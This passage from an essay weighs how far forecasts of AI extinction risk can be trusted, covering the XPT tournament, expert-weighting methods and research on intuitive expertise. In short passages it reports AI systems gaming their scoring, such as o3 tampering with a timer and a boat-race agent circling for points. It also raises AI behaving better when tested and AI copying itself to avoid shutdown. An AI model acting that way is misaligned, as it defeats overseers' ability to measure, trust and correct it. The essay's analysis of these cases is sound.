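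Another difficulty is that forecasters can be right about one route to a danger and underestimate another, as happened with the survey's question about weapons. OpenAI rates how far its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The median forecaster gave a 30 percent chance that the rating would rise from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and it did. Many forecasters had argued that models wouldn't invent new kinds of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But under OpenAI's rules, a model could also be rated "high" if it gave meaningful help to a person with only basic training, and these forecasters had underestimated that possibility.

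Even so, the "high" rating describes what a model could help someone do. To forecast an attack, a forecaster would also have to judge people's intentions and whether safeguards or the police would stop them. Predicting a test score gave none of the 421 forecasters a track record on those questions. In the XPT, too, forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of the long-term risks.

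Suppose Nadia thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AI systems will take over AI research by 2035, and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe if they do. Tom thinks the chances are 40 percent and 20 percent. Ignoring other routes to disaster, Nadia puts the risk at 0.8 percent and Tom at 8 percent. If AI systems do take over AI research in 2030, Nadia will have been the better forecaster of AI progress, but that gives Tom no reason to accept her 1 percent chance of catastrophe. Her estimate of the risk should then rise to 1 percent and his to 20 percent, so they will disagree by a factor of twenty instead of ten.

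## Probabilities of extinction that cannot yet be scored

Nadia and Tom are invented, but the XPT produced a real disagreement much like theirs. Besides its short-range questions, the tournament asked how likely various disasters were by 2100. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The table shows each group's median answer. The figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and those for AI come from Hadshar, who wrote up that part of the tournament with the institute.

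| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts in the last two rows are about 30 AI specialists, compared with 88 superforecasters. The specialists disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.25 percent or less and another quarter at 12 percent or more, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Hinton's 10 percent within ten years is far above both groups' medians for 2050, which were 1.1 percent for the specialists and 0.03 percent for the superforecasters. However, both groups answered four years before he gave his figure to the BBC.

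The makeup of the two groups may explain some of the gap. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction from AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs.

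The way the organisers asked for probabilities may also have affected the answers. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages made estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower, though the examples shown with the question may have caused part of the difference. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less easily swayed, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still be as large as the gap between the groups' medians.

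The superforecasters and the specialists disagreed mainly about what would happen after AI became very capable, rather than about whether it would. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 percent and the specialists' from 2 to 6 percent, so assuming AGI narrowed the gap only from about ninefold to sixfold.

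### Months of debate, few changed minds

Four months of paid debate in the XPT changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as Bayes' theorem requires, but less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, knowing they would not soon be proved wrong. As evidence, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. This pattern is consistent with their explanation, but also with a sincere belief that the danger will come from systems nobody has built yet.

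Some participants blamed the format, which was written comment threads. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a more intensive attempt in spring 2023. The researchers recruited 22 people who already disagreed strongly. Eleven were "concerned" specialists, recommended by effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The other eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31, some of it in video calls.

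The concerned and sceptical groups forecast "existential catastrophe" from AI by 2100, which included a collapse lasting at least a million years as well as extinction, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the XPT's. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The debate accounted for little of this change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

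Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the stalemate. Such stubbornness isn't unique to debates about AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked on joint projects with their opponents. About 34 percent said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said nobody's had, and 41 percent found the question too complicated for a yes or no.

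The two sides agreed on more than one would expect from their headline numbers. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. For a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, which included extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery, the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance and the concerned group 40 percent. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

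The Forecasting Research Institute traces much of this disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also trusted arguments with many theoretical steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future. The groups disagree about which past cases count as similar, and no fact about AI would settle that quickly.

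Both sides still had to name evidence that would change their minds by 2030. Their best question was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said a real demonstration would worry them in a way that theory had not, and the concerned group said years of progress without one would reassure them. Otherwise, the two sides mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group cared most about research on whether developers can make AI systems pursue the goals they intend, known as alignment, while the sceptics cared about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power in harmful ways.

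The METR question was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent. No question could have been expected to narrow it much more, because if people on both sides expected some result to bring them together, they would already disagree less.

### What survival would prove

Suppose everyone waits until 2100 and AI hasn't caused extinction. Under the superforecasters' median the chance of that outcome was 0.9962, and under the specialists' it was 0.97. By the odds method used earlier, survival favours the superforecasters by

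0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03.

If extinction did not occur, a person who began undecided between the two estimates would end up 50.7 percent confident in the lower one, the superforecasters'. It would take about 86 such outcomes, each independent of the others, to favour that estimate by ten to one. Extinction would favour the specialists by about eight to one, but nobody would be left to score the forecasts. After a lesser catastrophe, survivors could still score them. If AI killed more than a tenth of humanity, that would favour the specialists by 5.6 to 1, while a century without such a catastrophe would favour the superforecasters by only 1.11 to 1.

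Forecasts of extinction can't yet be scored, but they can be compared with the same forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the XPT's settled questions and the various risk estimates, none of them statistically significant. If the most accurate forecasters had also given lower estimates of extinction, that would have been some reason to prefer lower estimates.

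The test could easily have missed a real connection, so its result doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-range risk. Participants differed little in accuracy, and luck can greatly affect scores on only 38 questions. If luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.15, roughly the smallest correlation distinguishable from zero with 169 participants. But until somebody finds a connection, neither group can use its short-range record to claim that its extinction estimate is better.

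Picking individual forecasters with excellent records won't settle how high the risk is either, because the choice of forecaster may determine the estimate. A reader of the institute's announcement listed several such forecasters, including a team called Samotsvety, who put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster did.

More questions will close in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9 percent chance and superforecasters gave it 1 percent. If he does, the experts will have judged the speed of AI progress much better than the superforecasters, though they could still be wrong about how AI affects people.

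### Substitutes for an outcome

One substitute is reciprocal scoring, in which the XPT rewarded participants for predicting each other's long-range forecasts. Superforecasters did better at this than experts, and within both groups the people who did best gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.088 percent among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 percent among the top fifth of AI specialists, a group of five people. There is some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also forecast short-range questions well, but none yet for long-range questions.

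The method assumes that effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that looking for the truth is their best way to guess what others will say. The second assumption is doubtful here. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters led only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community and often discuss forecasts with each other, so they may already know their friends' opinions. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the XPT's published medians now give future forecasters an easy number to copy. They also doubt the first assumption, because more effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth when there is so little evidence.

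Another substitute for scoring is to identify early signs of danger and see whether they appear. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds on extinction from AI. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their views.

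By this measure, an event matters more if it is reasonably likely and would change people's estimates a lot. In an example from the adversarial collaboration's report, someone puts the risk at 25 percent and names a reassuring development that has a 20 percent chance of happening. Her estimate will fall to 6.2 percent if it happens and rise to 29.7 percent if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average 25 percent, as they must. The Forecasting Research Institute considers learning the answer to such a question at least 5 to 10 percent as informative as learning whether the catastrophe will happen.

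The most informative question in *Conditional Trees* was whether, by 2050, AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. It scored 6.3 percent on the same kind of scale. Another question, whether AI systems would deprive many people in some country of money, votes or freedom of movement by 2030, scored 3.6 percent. The researchers also tested ten popular questions from forecasting websites. None scored above 0.3 percent, and one about machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14 percent. The public therefore spends much of its forecasting effort on questions whose answers would hardly change these forecasters' estimates of extinction risk.

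These scores depend on people knowing how they will react. After a surprise, Tetlock's hedgehogs changed their minds far less than they should have, given their own earlier forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues hope to check after 2030 whether their participants do better. The scores also measure changes in belief rather than in danger, so if everyone in a group shares a mistaken theory, an event can be very informative to them even if it has nothing to do with extinction. Still, whether an AI system has frozen people's bank accounts is worth knowing for its own sake, and it can be checked within a few years.

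### The case for ignoring the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor call the XPT the best exercise of its kind but think governments should ignore its extinction estimates. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI. They don't object in principle to putting probabilities on unique events.

One way to estimate the probability of extinction is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. Forecasters have compared AI with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons helps estimate whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate from a well-tested theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids, but no such theory exists for AI. When Narayanan and Kapoor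 read the reasons given by participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), they found mostly speculation that anyone could produce, such as the idea that an AI system might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone.

That leaves personal judgment, which a forecaster would have to back with a record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could show skill with very small probabilities. They compare two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a figure below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet their forecasts differ on only one question in a hundred, and even there their scores differ very little. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first would score better under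 the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events hides the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either rule. If every question was about an event with less than a 1 percent chance, about 1,000 would be enough. Such a project would be large but feasible. It would show who is good at forecasting rare events of familiar kinds, such as coups in stable countries, but it wouldn't answer the objection that extinction from AI is unlike anything in the test.

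Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, for two reasons. People who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting, and the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates of rare events so heavily that an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a number near the top of his range. The second reason is weaker than it seems, because the answer with the best expected score is also the right one for deciding whether a precaution is worthwhile. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent will do best by answering about 0.5 percent, which is near the top of his range.

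The evidence doesn't support a general preference for superforecasters' estimates over specialists'. The two groups tied on the XPT's settled questions, and nuclear specialists beat generalists in 25-year forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor nonetheless say that anyone who insists on using the numbers should prefer the superforecasters', because past research shows that specialists forecast worse. Their claim that nobody has shown any of these estimates to be even roughly accurate is better supported.

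### Deciding with a range

Governments have to accept or reject precautions anyway, and each choice commits them to some view of the risk. Suppose a measure costs C and removes a share r of the risk, and that extinction would be a loss of L. If *p* is the probability of extinction, the measure is worth its cost when

p > C / (r × L).

Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk of human extinction from AI. Valuing each of 8 billion lives at $1 million makes the loss $8,000 trillion, so the measure is worth funding if the probability of extinction from AI is higher than the measure's cost divided by $800 trillion. A minister who rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below that threshold, even if she never mentions a probability.

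| Cost of the measure | Worth it if the risk is above | At the specialists' 3% | At the superforecasters' 0.38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.0025% | Yes | Yes |
| $5 trillion | 0.625% | Yes | No |
| $50 trillion | 6.25% | No | No |

The disagreement between the groups matters only for the $5 trillion measure. A government can decide on the other two without knowing which group is right, and the cheapest would be justified even if a superforecaster's estimate were a hundred times too high.

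The XPT's participants made choices that fit this pattern. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among catastrophic risks. When superforecasters divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world that was not yet spending anything on these risks, they put nuclear war first. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

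Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of arithmetic because it can justify almost any precaution, however costly. If L includes every person who might ever be born, the threshold falls to practically zero. The table avoids this by counting only people alive today, but that is a value judgment that forecasters have no special authority to make. Even by that count, a 1 percent risk would justify spending up to $8 trillion, so Narayanan and Kapoor want to know where the 1 percent comes from.

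Analysts can at least show how much depends on the disputed number. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts from both XPT groups to examine whether scientific progress is worth the dangers it may bring. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, would replace the single probability with two figures. If a die has a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides that nobody has seen, the evidence firmly supports only a one-in-six chance of a star, but the chance could be as high as four in six. Reporting both figures shows how much is unknown, but it doesn't settle what a government should do when one figure is above the threshold and the other below it, as with the $5 trillion measure.

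How much of the risk a measure would remove is at least as uncertain as the risk itself, and the measure could even increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably make extinction more likely. If they are right, the case against restrictions gets stronger as the probability of extinction rises. But their claim about restrictions is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, with no better track record than the estimates they criticise. Englander, commenting on their essay, asked how they could be confident in this claim when forecasts are so unreliable, and whether policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

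Two people who both put the risk at 3 percent can disagree completely about a ban on the most capable AI systems. To help a government choose, forecasters would have to estimate the risk with the ban and without it. The XPT didn't collect these estimates, and the conditional questions that Hadshar reports from the follow-up survey concern only the arrival of AGI or explosive economic growth.

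## When expert judgment can be trusted without a long track record

Some people earn trust without anyone scoring their forecasts. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns can sometimes tell that a baby has a life-threatening infection before the blood test comes back positive. When researchers first asked how they knew, the nurses couldn't explain. Detailed interviews about particular babies revealed the signs the nurses relied on, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

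*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain reliable cues to what is happening or about to happen, and the expert must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Gary Klein had spent his career studying skilled professionals such as firefighters, while Daniel Kahneman had focused on how intuition goes wrong. They expected to disagree about when to trust intuition, but both accepted these conditions. Reliable cues don't have to make the outcome certain, since a good poker player still loses hands even though her better bets pay off over time.

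Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. A specialist may therefore spend decades in a field and learn very little about the parts of it that follow no pattern.

### Where professionals develop real skill

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, used differences between tasks to explain why researchers disagreed about experts. Those who studied decisions had looked mainly at fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, and found poor judgment. Those who studied thinking had looked at fields such as physics and found skill. Kahneman and Klein reproduce his two lists of professions:

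| Experienced people judged well | Experienced people judged poorly |
|---|---|
| Astronomers, physicists, mathematicians | Stockbrokers |
| Test pilots, chess masters | Clinical psychologists, psychiatrists |
| Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors | College admissions officers, personnel selectors |
| Accountants, insurance analysts, photo interpreters | Court judges, intelligence analysts |

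Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they did some parts of their work well and others badly. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid bills and bad at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven skill is typical. The Canadian intelligence analysts whose forecasts were very well calibrated are another reason not to judge a profession as a whole.

Experts often can't tell where their own skill ends. Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could foresee how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. A specialist's conviction is therefore poor evidence that she is right. Klein's firefighters and engineers seemed less prone to such overconfidence, perhaps because their mistakes had quick and personal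 consequences.

Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting among the tasks with practically no reliable cues. They ask readers to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The century would surely have gone differently, but nobody can say how. They also say Tetlock's original study showed that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, which overstates the result because the undergraduates in the study did so badly.

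Their verdict on the long term was also too sweeping. Tetlock's nuclear specialists could still tell which countries were likely to have nuclear weapons 25 years ahead and which were not, which Tetlock and colleagues attributed to the subject's causal regularity. But those specialists had never had quick feedback on 25-year forecasts. They probably did well because they knew what a country needs to build a bomb, which people can learn without practice at forecasting.

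The two conditions apply to intuition, or judgments that come to mind without deliberate reasoning. An astronomer who calculates the date of an eclipse doesn't have to meet them, because other people can check the calculation. When a specialist's subject doesn't meet them, listeners have no reason to accept her hunch, but they can still ask for an argument or a model and test it.

Statistical rules can also do better than people where the cues are weak, because rules apply those cues consistently and people don't. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. Rules beat professionals' judgment in 63 of the studies and lost in eight. But there are no past cases of human extinction from which to build a rule.

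### Five kinds of claim about a risk

A warning about AI usually combines several claims, and the two conditions fit some of them much better than others.

| Kind of claim | Example | Reliable cues? | Quick feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present fact | This model can find security flaws in a company's software | Yes | Yes |
| Mechanism | Systems trained to raise a score will exploit mistakes in the scoring | Yes, for existing systems | Yes, for existing systems |
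| Effect of an intervention | This training method makes a model lie less often | Often, in experiments | Yes in experiments, rarely for laws |
| Date | AI systems will take over AI research by 2030 | Some, over a year or two | Slow and infrequent |
| Overall probability | There is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years | None known | None |

Claims about present facts meet both conditions best. A researcher who tests AI systems every week guesses what they can do and often learns the same day whether she was right. Her judgment about current systems deserves a good deal of trust, much like the nurse's.

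The feedback can mislead even here. Kahneman and Klein describe a physician in the early twentieth century who seemed able to sense which patients would soon develop typhoid. He confirmed his suspicions by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he was giving them the disease. If an AI system behaves better whenever it can tell that someone is testing it, its testers are in a similar position. They will grow more confident with every test without learning how the system behaves when nobody is testing it.

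Claims about mechanisms and interventions meet the conditions only where experiments can test them. Researchers can train two versions of an AI model, one with a safety method and one without, and compare them. They can't yet do this with systems far more capable than people. Firefighters have the same problem in a skyscraper whose steel frame has unexpectedly lost its heat protection, because their experience comes from buildings that behave differently. Similarly, an epidemiologist can learn from trials how well a vaccine works, but has far fewer chances to learn what a travel ban does.

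The effects of laws and treaties are harder still to judge. Hinton's proposed rule that models be proven safe before release might work as drug regulation does, or it might lead companies to move their research elsewhere. AI researchers get no practice at judging which is more likely, so a scholar of regulation who has compared many such rules is probably a better guide.

Forecasts of when something will happen meet the two conditions poorly. Trends help with forecasts a year or two ahead, but a researcher who predicts the year when machines will replace all human labour will make that forecast only a few times in her career and may retire before learning whether she was right. Estimates of the overall probability of extinction meet neither condition. A specialist's estimate may still be right, but her long experience with AI systems is no reason to accept it without other evidence.

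### Can specialists do without foresight?

Bueno de Mesquita argues that expertise means knowing an unusual amount about a subject, and that nobody trains experts to turn that knowledge into predictions. He notes that during the Cold War, liberal and conservative analysts knew the same facts about the superpowers' arsenals. Liberals still predicted that the arms race would end in disaster without treaties, while conservatives predicted that strong weapons and alliances would keep the peace, so more facts about missiles wouldn't have settled the disagreement.

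He would leave prediction to explicit methods like his own model, provided they beat the alternatives, work on outcomes nobody knew when the forecast was made, and can be taught to someone else. He also questions who counts as the relevant expert. He thinks someone who studies why governments tighten or loosen control is at least as sensible a person to ask about future human-rights policy in China as a China specialist. By the same reasoning, a forecast about losing control of AI needs people who study how companies and governments handle dangerous technology, as well as people who build AI.

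Larrick and Feiler define expertise more strictly and include superior, reproducible performance in their criteria. The dispute is partly about what "expertise" means. But if Bueno de Mesquita is right, Tetlock's results give reason to doubt only specialists' predictions, not their reliability as sources of fact.

But a government can't separate knowledge from prediction so neatly, because it needs advisers to recommend actions as well as describe the present. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* states, "Every policy proposal is a prediction about how the future will transpire."

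Poast thinks analysts should look ahead by saying under what conditions an event would occur and why, because the world is too complex for anyone to predict particular events fully. Tetlock and his colleagues largely agree. Suppose a crowd of forecasters gives Iran a 30 percent chance of openly becoming a nuclear power in the coming year. Tetlock and his colleagues say a policymaker would find it far more useful than the estimate alone to know how that chance would change if the United States eased the sanctions Iran most resents, or instead tightened them and threatened a massive attack.

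A government can't decide what to do first from conditional forecasts alone, because it also needs to know how likely each disaster is. Suppose specialists agree that a safety rule for AI would halve the risk of a catastrophe, and that a vaccine programme would halve the risk of an equally bad pandemic at the same cost. If the chance of the AI catastrophe is 10 percent and the chance of the pandemic is 1 percent, the AI rule removes ten times as much risk. If the chances are reversed, the vaccine programme removes ten times as much, even though the specialists' conditional forecasts are the same.

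The objection applies equally to the view that specialists should supply knowledge but not forecasts. No one can rank a harm against others without estimating how likely it is, and if the specialists decline to do so, a minister will guess. Poast's advice therefore works best when specialists give the risk both with and without the measure, which requires the kind of probability estimate they are worst placed to give.

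### Cooke's method: test the experts first

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a way to get such numbers from experts who have no forecasting record. Analysts give the experts a test, which creates a short record without years of waiting. European and American nuclear authorities used the method in the 1990s, and officials on the Caribbean island of Montserrat relied on it during a long volcanic eruption.

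Analysts first write roughly ten or more questions about quantities in the experts' own field. The experts must not know the answers, but the analysts must know them or be able to find them out soon. For each question, an expert gives three values: a low one that she thinks the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a middle one with a 50 percent chance, and a high one with a 95 percent chance. These values divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true answers across all the questions.

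The analysts then measure how far the results depart from those shares. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix setting out Cooke's formulas, gives the departure as

2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)].

N is the number of questions, each *s* is the share of true answers that fell in a band, and each *p* is the share that should have. The expert's accuracy score, a measure of calibration, is the probability that someone with correct ranges would do at least this badly by bad luck. A score near 1 is excellent, and a score near 0 means her ranges are almost certainly wrong.

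An expert could score well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so analysts also score informativeness, which measures how narrow the ranges are compared with an even spread over all plausible values. Doubling this score means roughly halving the distance between the low and high values. An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy times informativeness, but is zero if her accuracy is below a cutoff. The analysts choose the cutoff that makes the pooled answers score best on the test.

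In an invented example, three volcanologists take a ten-question test and then estimate how much ash an eruption would drop on a town. Their estimates imply the probabilities in the last column. The cutoff is 0.05.

| Expert | True answers in each band | Accuracy | Informativeness | Weight | Chance that ash collapses roofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 57% | 10% |
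| Ines | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 43% | 20% |
| Pavel | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.5 | 0% | 70% |

The pooled estimate is 0.57 × 10 + 0.43 × 20, or about 14 percent, compared with 33 percent for a plain average of all three estimates. Pavel gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them when only one should have. The test took an afternoon and detected the same kind of overconfidence that Tetlock found in political experts over twenty years.

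A ten-question test can still pass an overconfident expert. If an expert's "90 percent" ranges contained only six of the ten true answers, with two falling below her ranges and two above, she would score 0.10 and pass the cutoff. Her low score would at least reduce the weight given to her judgments.

### How well the weights work

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) collected 49 studies with 516 experts on subjects from volcanoes and melting ice sheets to terrorism and geopolitics. Only 133 of the experts, about a quarter, passed the accuracy test by scoring above 0.05. But most panels included at least one or two who passed, so testing experts in advance is worthwhile.

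To check whether luck explained the differences between experts, Cooke and his colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times. If the experts were all equally good, the real panel should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95 percent of the shuffles. Luck alone should have produced that result in only two or three studies. Experts in the same field therefore differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty.

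It's less clear how much the weights improve the pooled answer. Cooke and his colleagues calculated weights from about 80 percent of each study's test questions and tested them on the rest. Weighted pools had a better combined score than equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies. However, the weighted pools were slightly less accurate on average, at 0.43 against 0.54, and scored better overall because their ranges were narrower. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found the same pattern in 33 of these studies. A government that mainly fears a disaster outside the predicted range might reasonably prefer the wider ranges of an equally weighted pool.

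Robert Clemen, one of the critics, checked the weighting differently, leaving out one test question at a time, recalculating the weights and measuring how well the pool predicted the missing answer. Weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng extended the check and found a clear advantage for weighting across 28 studies, but no significant advantage across 40.

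Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against weighting. Suppose one expert says that a coin lands heads 80 percent of the time, another says 20 percent, and ten tosses have given five heads and five tails. Both experts deserve equal weight, and their weighted average is 50 percent, which is correct. If one tail is left out, the other nine tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the weighted average gives tails only a 32 percent chance and is then tested on the missing tail. Leaving out a head causes the opposite error, so the weighted average looks bad every time.

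This reply is convincing about that particular check, but Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both of the large validations. Every check also has to use test questions, because analysts rarely learn the answers to the questions they need experts for. The studies show that people who do well on some test questions do well on similar ones, but they don't show whether that skill carries over to rare events.

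For a volcano, skill on test questions plausibly carries over to forecasts, because a question about the ash from a past eruption concerns the same physics as a question about the next one. For AI, good test questions about the near future would be easy to write. Analysts could ask how a new model will score on an unpublished exam, how often it will cheat on a programming task, or how many hours outside testers will need to break its safeguards. The answers would arrive within months and show which specialists know the limits of their knowledge about present systems. This would be worth doing, since none of Cooke's 49 studies was about AI.

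Cooke's method, which weights experts by their accuracy on questions with known answers, would give little support to anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI. Nobody knows of such a question that resembles it as closely as one volcanic eruption resembles another, and the XPT found no link between accuracy on short-range questions and estimates of long-term risk. An analyst could still use Cooke's formulas to pool those estimates into a precise-looking figure, but the weights would reflect how well people had predicted exam scores.

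### Warnings that came true

Some AI specialists have a different kind of record, one of warnings without dates or probabilities. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Christiano and colleagues warned that a system trained to raise a score might do so without doing the job. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its vision. Later that year, OpenAI reported that a system trained to play a boat-racing game had learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and never finishing the race. In 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to make a program run faster, had sometimes tampered with the timer.

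The 2016 paper's warning was right, and it concerned a mechanism, which is a kind of claim that experiments can test. It also extended a known pattern to more capable systems. In the 1990s, a researcher who bred simulated creatures for speed got tall ones that simply fell over. The warning is therefore good evidence that specialists understand how training goes wrong, but weaker evidence that they can foresee something without precedent.

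How much the successful prediction that AI systems would exploit bad scoring should raise anyone's fear of extinction depends on how strongly optimists expected it too. If a pessimist gave this behaviour a 95 percent chance of appearing and an optimist gave it 80 percent, then by Goldman's odds method its appearance favours the pessimist by only about 1.2 to 1. An optimist can accept that AI systems exploit bad scoring and still think engineers will fix the scoring.

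Poast gives the older example of the economist John Maynard Keynes, who warned after the First World War that the peace treaty had made "great privation and great risks to society" unavoidable. Poast calls this a classic accurate long-range prediction, but adds that for each one like it, many others were far off. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody in 1919 could have foreseen the particular events that led to the next war, such as the rise of the Nazi Party. They also suspect that many critics of the treaty later supported appeasing Hitler, which would mean that people who were right about the danger still gave bad advice about it.

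A record of warnings is weak evidence of good judgment unless someone has counted the misses. Suppose a writer issues 20 warnings, each vague enough to have an independent 20 percent chance of seeming to come true whether or not she understands the subject. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 percent. If her admirers remember only that one, they will think she can predict the future.

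AI specialists have also made wrong predictions. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive text on a large scale. It released the full version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Kokotajlo's successful 2021 post also predicted a wave of AI propaganda that didn't arrive. These cases are hard to grade. OpenAI had said only that misuse could happen, and the delay may have helped prevent it.

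Researchers have documented the successful predictions more carefully. Since 2018, Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind has kept a public list of AI systems that exploited their scoring. The list shows that the problem is real and widespread, but it leaves out systems that did what their designers wanted and other dangers that specialists predicted. A fair count would grade every prediction in a fixed set of documents, as Mullins did with old technology forecasts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed five problems, and exploiting a badly designed score was only one. Before grading the other four, pessimists and optimists would have to agree on what would count as a failed prediction.

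## What the evidence means for experts' claim to decide

If a specialist had an excellent record of forecasting exactly the kind of danger a government was worried about, people would have good reason to believe her, but that wouldn't settle whether she should decide what the government does. The political philosopher David Estlund calls rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy" and denies that knowing better gives anyone a right to rule.

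The argument he opposes goes back to Plato:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, whoever makes them.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions those are.
3. So those people should rule.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore explains in *Democratic Reason* (2009) that Estlund accepts the first two claims but denies that the third follows. Estlund thinks political power needs a justification that citizens can't reasonably reject, and they can reasonably reject any group's claim to be the experts who should rule. A panel of engineers may know best how likely a reactor is to leak, but people living next to the site can still object to letting the panel decide whether to build there, since the engineers might care much less than the residents do about people having to move.

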